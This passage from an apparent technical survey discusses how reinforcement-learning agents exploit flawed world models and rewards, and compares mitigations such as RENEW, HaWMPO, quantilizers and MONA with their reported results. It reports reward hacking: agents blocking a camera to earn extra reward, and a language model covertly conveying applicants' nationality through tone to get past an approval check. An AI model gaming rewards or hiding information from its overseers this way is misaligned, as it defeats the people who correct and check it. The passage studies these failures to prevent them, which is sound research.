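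A second engine with a different integration method could expose some bugs. For example, ordinary and implicit Euler would soon produce different motion from the same fast twitch. But two engines that check for collisions only at their time steps could both let the same body pass through a wall.

### Collecting data where the policy goes

Data aggregation tries to correct the world model where the current policy uses it. The name comes from DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 for imitating an expert. The program runs its current policy, and an expert gives the right action for each state the policy reaches. The program then retrains on all the data collected so far. For a world model, the environment can take the expert's place, because it supplies the actual state that follows each action.

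Updating a world model with recordings of the policy in action can correct errors that nobody has noticed. If the policy relies on a false prediction, carrying out the behavior records what really happens. *WoVR* updates its model this way, with recordings of its improved policy. But each round corrects the model only where the policy went, and the next policy may find another error elsewhere. The method doesn't always help, as Agrawal and colleagues found with their gradient planner.

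The method also requires running a policy that may be exploiting the model, which can be expensive or dangerous on a car or a surgical robot. If the environment that supplies the new data has a bug, as with the half-cheetah, the data can't correct it.

### Repairing a model from preferences

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting a world model with human judgments instead of new recordings. A person sees two predicted transitions and says which is more physically plausible. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which rollout is more successful might choose one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

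Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to transition A. The method treats the chance that a person prefers A to B as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training on the recorded preferences raises the probability the model assigns to the plausible transition relative to the other. Most of RENEW's questions are about starting states where the three networks in an ensemble disagree. The baseline uses the same number of questions, but about starting states chosen at random.

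Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained each network on 500 transitions from a maze, then used 1,600 preference labels to improve it. The figures are the percentages of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs:

| Maze | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

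In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, random questions made the original model worse, while RENEW improved it. The result reversed on two control tasks with continuous states when both methods had plenty of training updates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the reversal is partly because disagreement is a noisier sign of error in continuous states.

A program that knew the true next state supplied the preference labels in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method copes with human mistakes. Each preference also carries little information, so to learn a model from scratch, the method needed about a million labels to match or beat training on 1,000 recorded transitions.

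The tests measured the repaired model's accuracy but did not include training a policy in it. A 10-by-10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so an accuracy of 97.2 percent could leave about 11 of them wrong. A single false gap in a wall might be enough for a planner to exploit. RENEW looks for disagreement among three networks, so it would tend to miss errors that all three share.

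### Reducing the reward for hallucinated success

*HaWMPO* leaves the video world model unchanged and reduces the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. The model generates eight frames at a time from a robot's planned actions. A separate network gives each clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the program changes the reward R to:

adjusted reward = (1 − α · H) · R

The researchers trained the scoring network on clips generated for actions whose real outcomes they had recorded. They compared each clip with its recording on depth, motion and visual features, added a measure of image quality, and combined the four into a target score. The trained network can score new rollouts without a recording.

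The researchers then tested the network on 50 clips, 18 of which people had labeled as hallucinated. The network scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so sharp, attractive frames were not evidence that the events in them could happen.

In the policy tests, each method trained for 200 steps in a world model that stayed fixed. The figures are success rates on three groups of LIBERO robot tasks:

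| Task group | Policy before this training | WMPO | *WoVR*, without world-model updates | *HaWMPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object | 36.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The comparison leaves out *WoVR*'s updates to the world model, so it doesn't show that scoring hallucinations works better than collecting new data. The score also lowered success on the Goal tasks at α = 0.3. Raising α to 1 brought success on those tasks to 66.2 percent, but the other two task groups did best at 0.3. On the Object tasks, success without the score fell from 54.2 to 49.6 percent between steps 120 and 200, a possible sign of exploitation, while success with the score barely changed.

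On a real robot, *HaWMPO* succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for *WoVR* and 27 for the original policy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The formula itself allows some exploitation. At α = 0.3, a clip with the worst score keeps 70 percent of its reward, so a hallucinated success still gets more than an accurately simulated failure. At α = 1, such a clip receives no reward, but the policy has more to gain from clips that the scoring network wrongly rates as reliable.

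### Choosing at random among good candidates

A search also doesn't have to maximize the score. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, draws candidates from a trusted distribution, such as ordinary behavior, and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q. No candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution.

In the toy game, the top 1 percent of ten-press sequences contains about 10,500 sequences, only one of which triggers the bug. A quantilizer picking at random from this group would choose it about 0.01 percent of the time, whereas a planner that checked every sequence would always choose it. But the quantilizer is also worse at finding good plans. If plans' true values are normally distributed, the top 1 percent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.9.

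This protection depends on the exploit being rare in the trusted distribution. If one candidate in a hundred triggers a profitable bug, the top 1 percent may consist entirely of exploits. Farquhar and colleagues add that the right fraction and distribution are hard to choose. They similarly object to penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting point, because the distance moved doesn't measure how dangerous its behavior is.

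### Optimizing one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues' own proposal is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which limits depth. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the program to choose the action with the highest value of:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The program can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer can recognize as useful. An early action that only sets up an exploit gets no credit for the false gain that follows.

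The longest-running test is a game on a 4-by-4 grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then deliver both. If this takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.10 points and gains 1, so an optimizer that looks far enough ahead will do it. The flaw is in the reward, but as in the exploits in earlier sections, early actions set up a later gain.

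Farquhar and colleagues solved the game with the intended rewards and used each state's value as the approval. Ordinary PPO ended up exploiting the camera in 91.5 percent of games and behaving as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the agent never exploited the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA also removed the exploit from a policy that had started out using it every time, so it did more than prevent the agent from discovering the exploit.

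In experiments that varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, longer horizons made the exploit more common. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons. Without approval, an agent with a very short horizon could not finish the task.

MONA's performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the trained program does at least as well as that expert. But MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because people could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic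 harm.

The overseer must also avoid judging actions by their outcomes. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers tried calculating approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the copy's decisions depended on it. For the same reason, an overseer who judged actions by running them forward in a buggy simulator could approve the setup for an exploit.

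MONA does not remove exploits available in a single step. In a coding test, the program could still have written out the expected answers instead of solving the problem. MONA would also not prevent the exploit in Feldt's aircraft brake problem, where one enormous force earned the perfect score. It probably doesn't prevent exploits that work by repetition either, because each twitch or cartwheel can earn reward almost immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even a delayed exploit remains possible if its first steps happen to look good for other reasons.

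*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behavior and of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of games. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer can prevent a capable agent from cheating.
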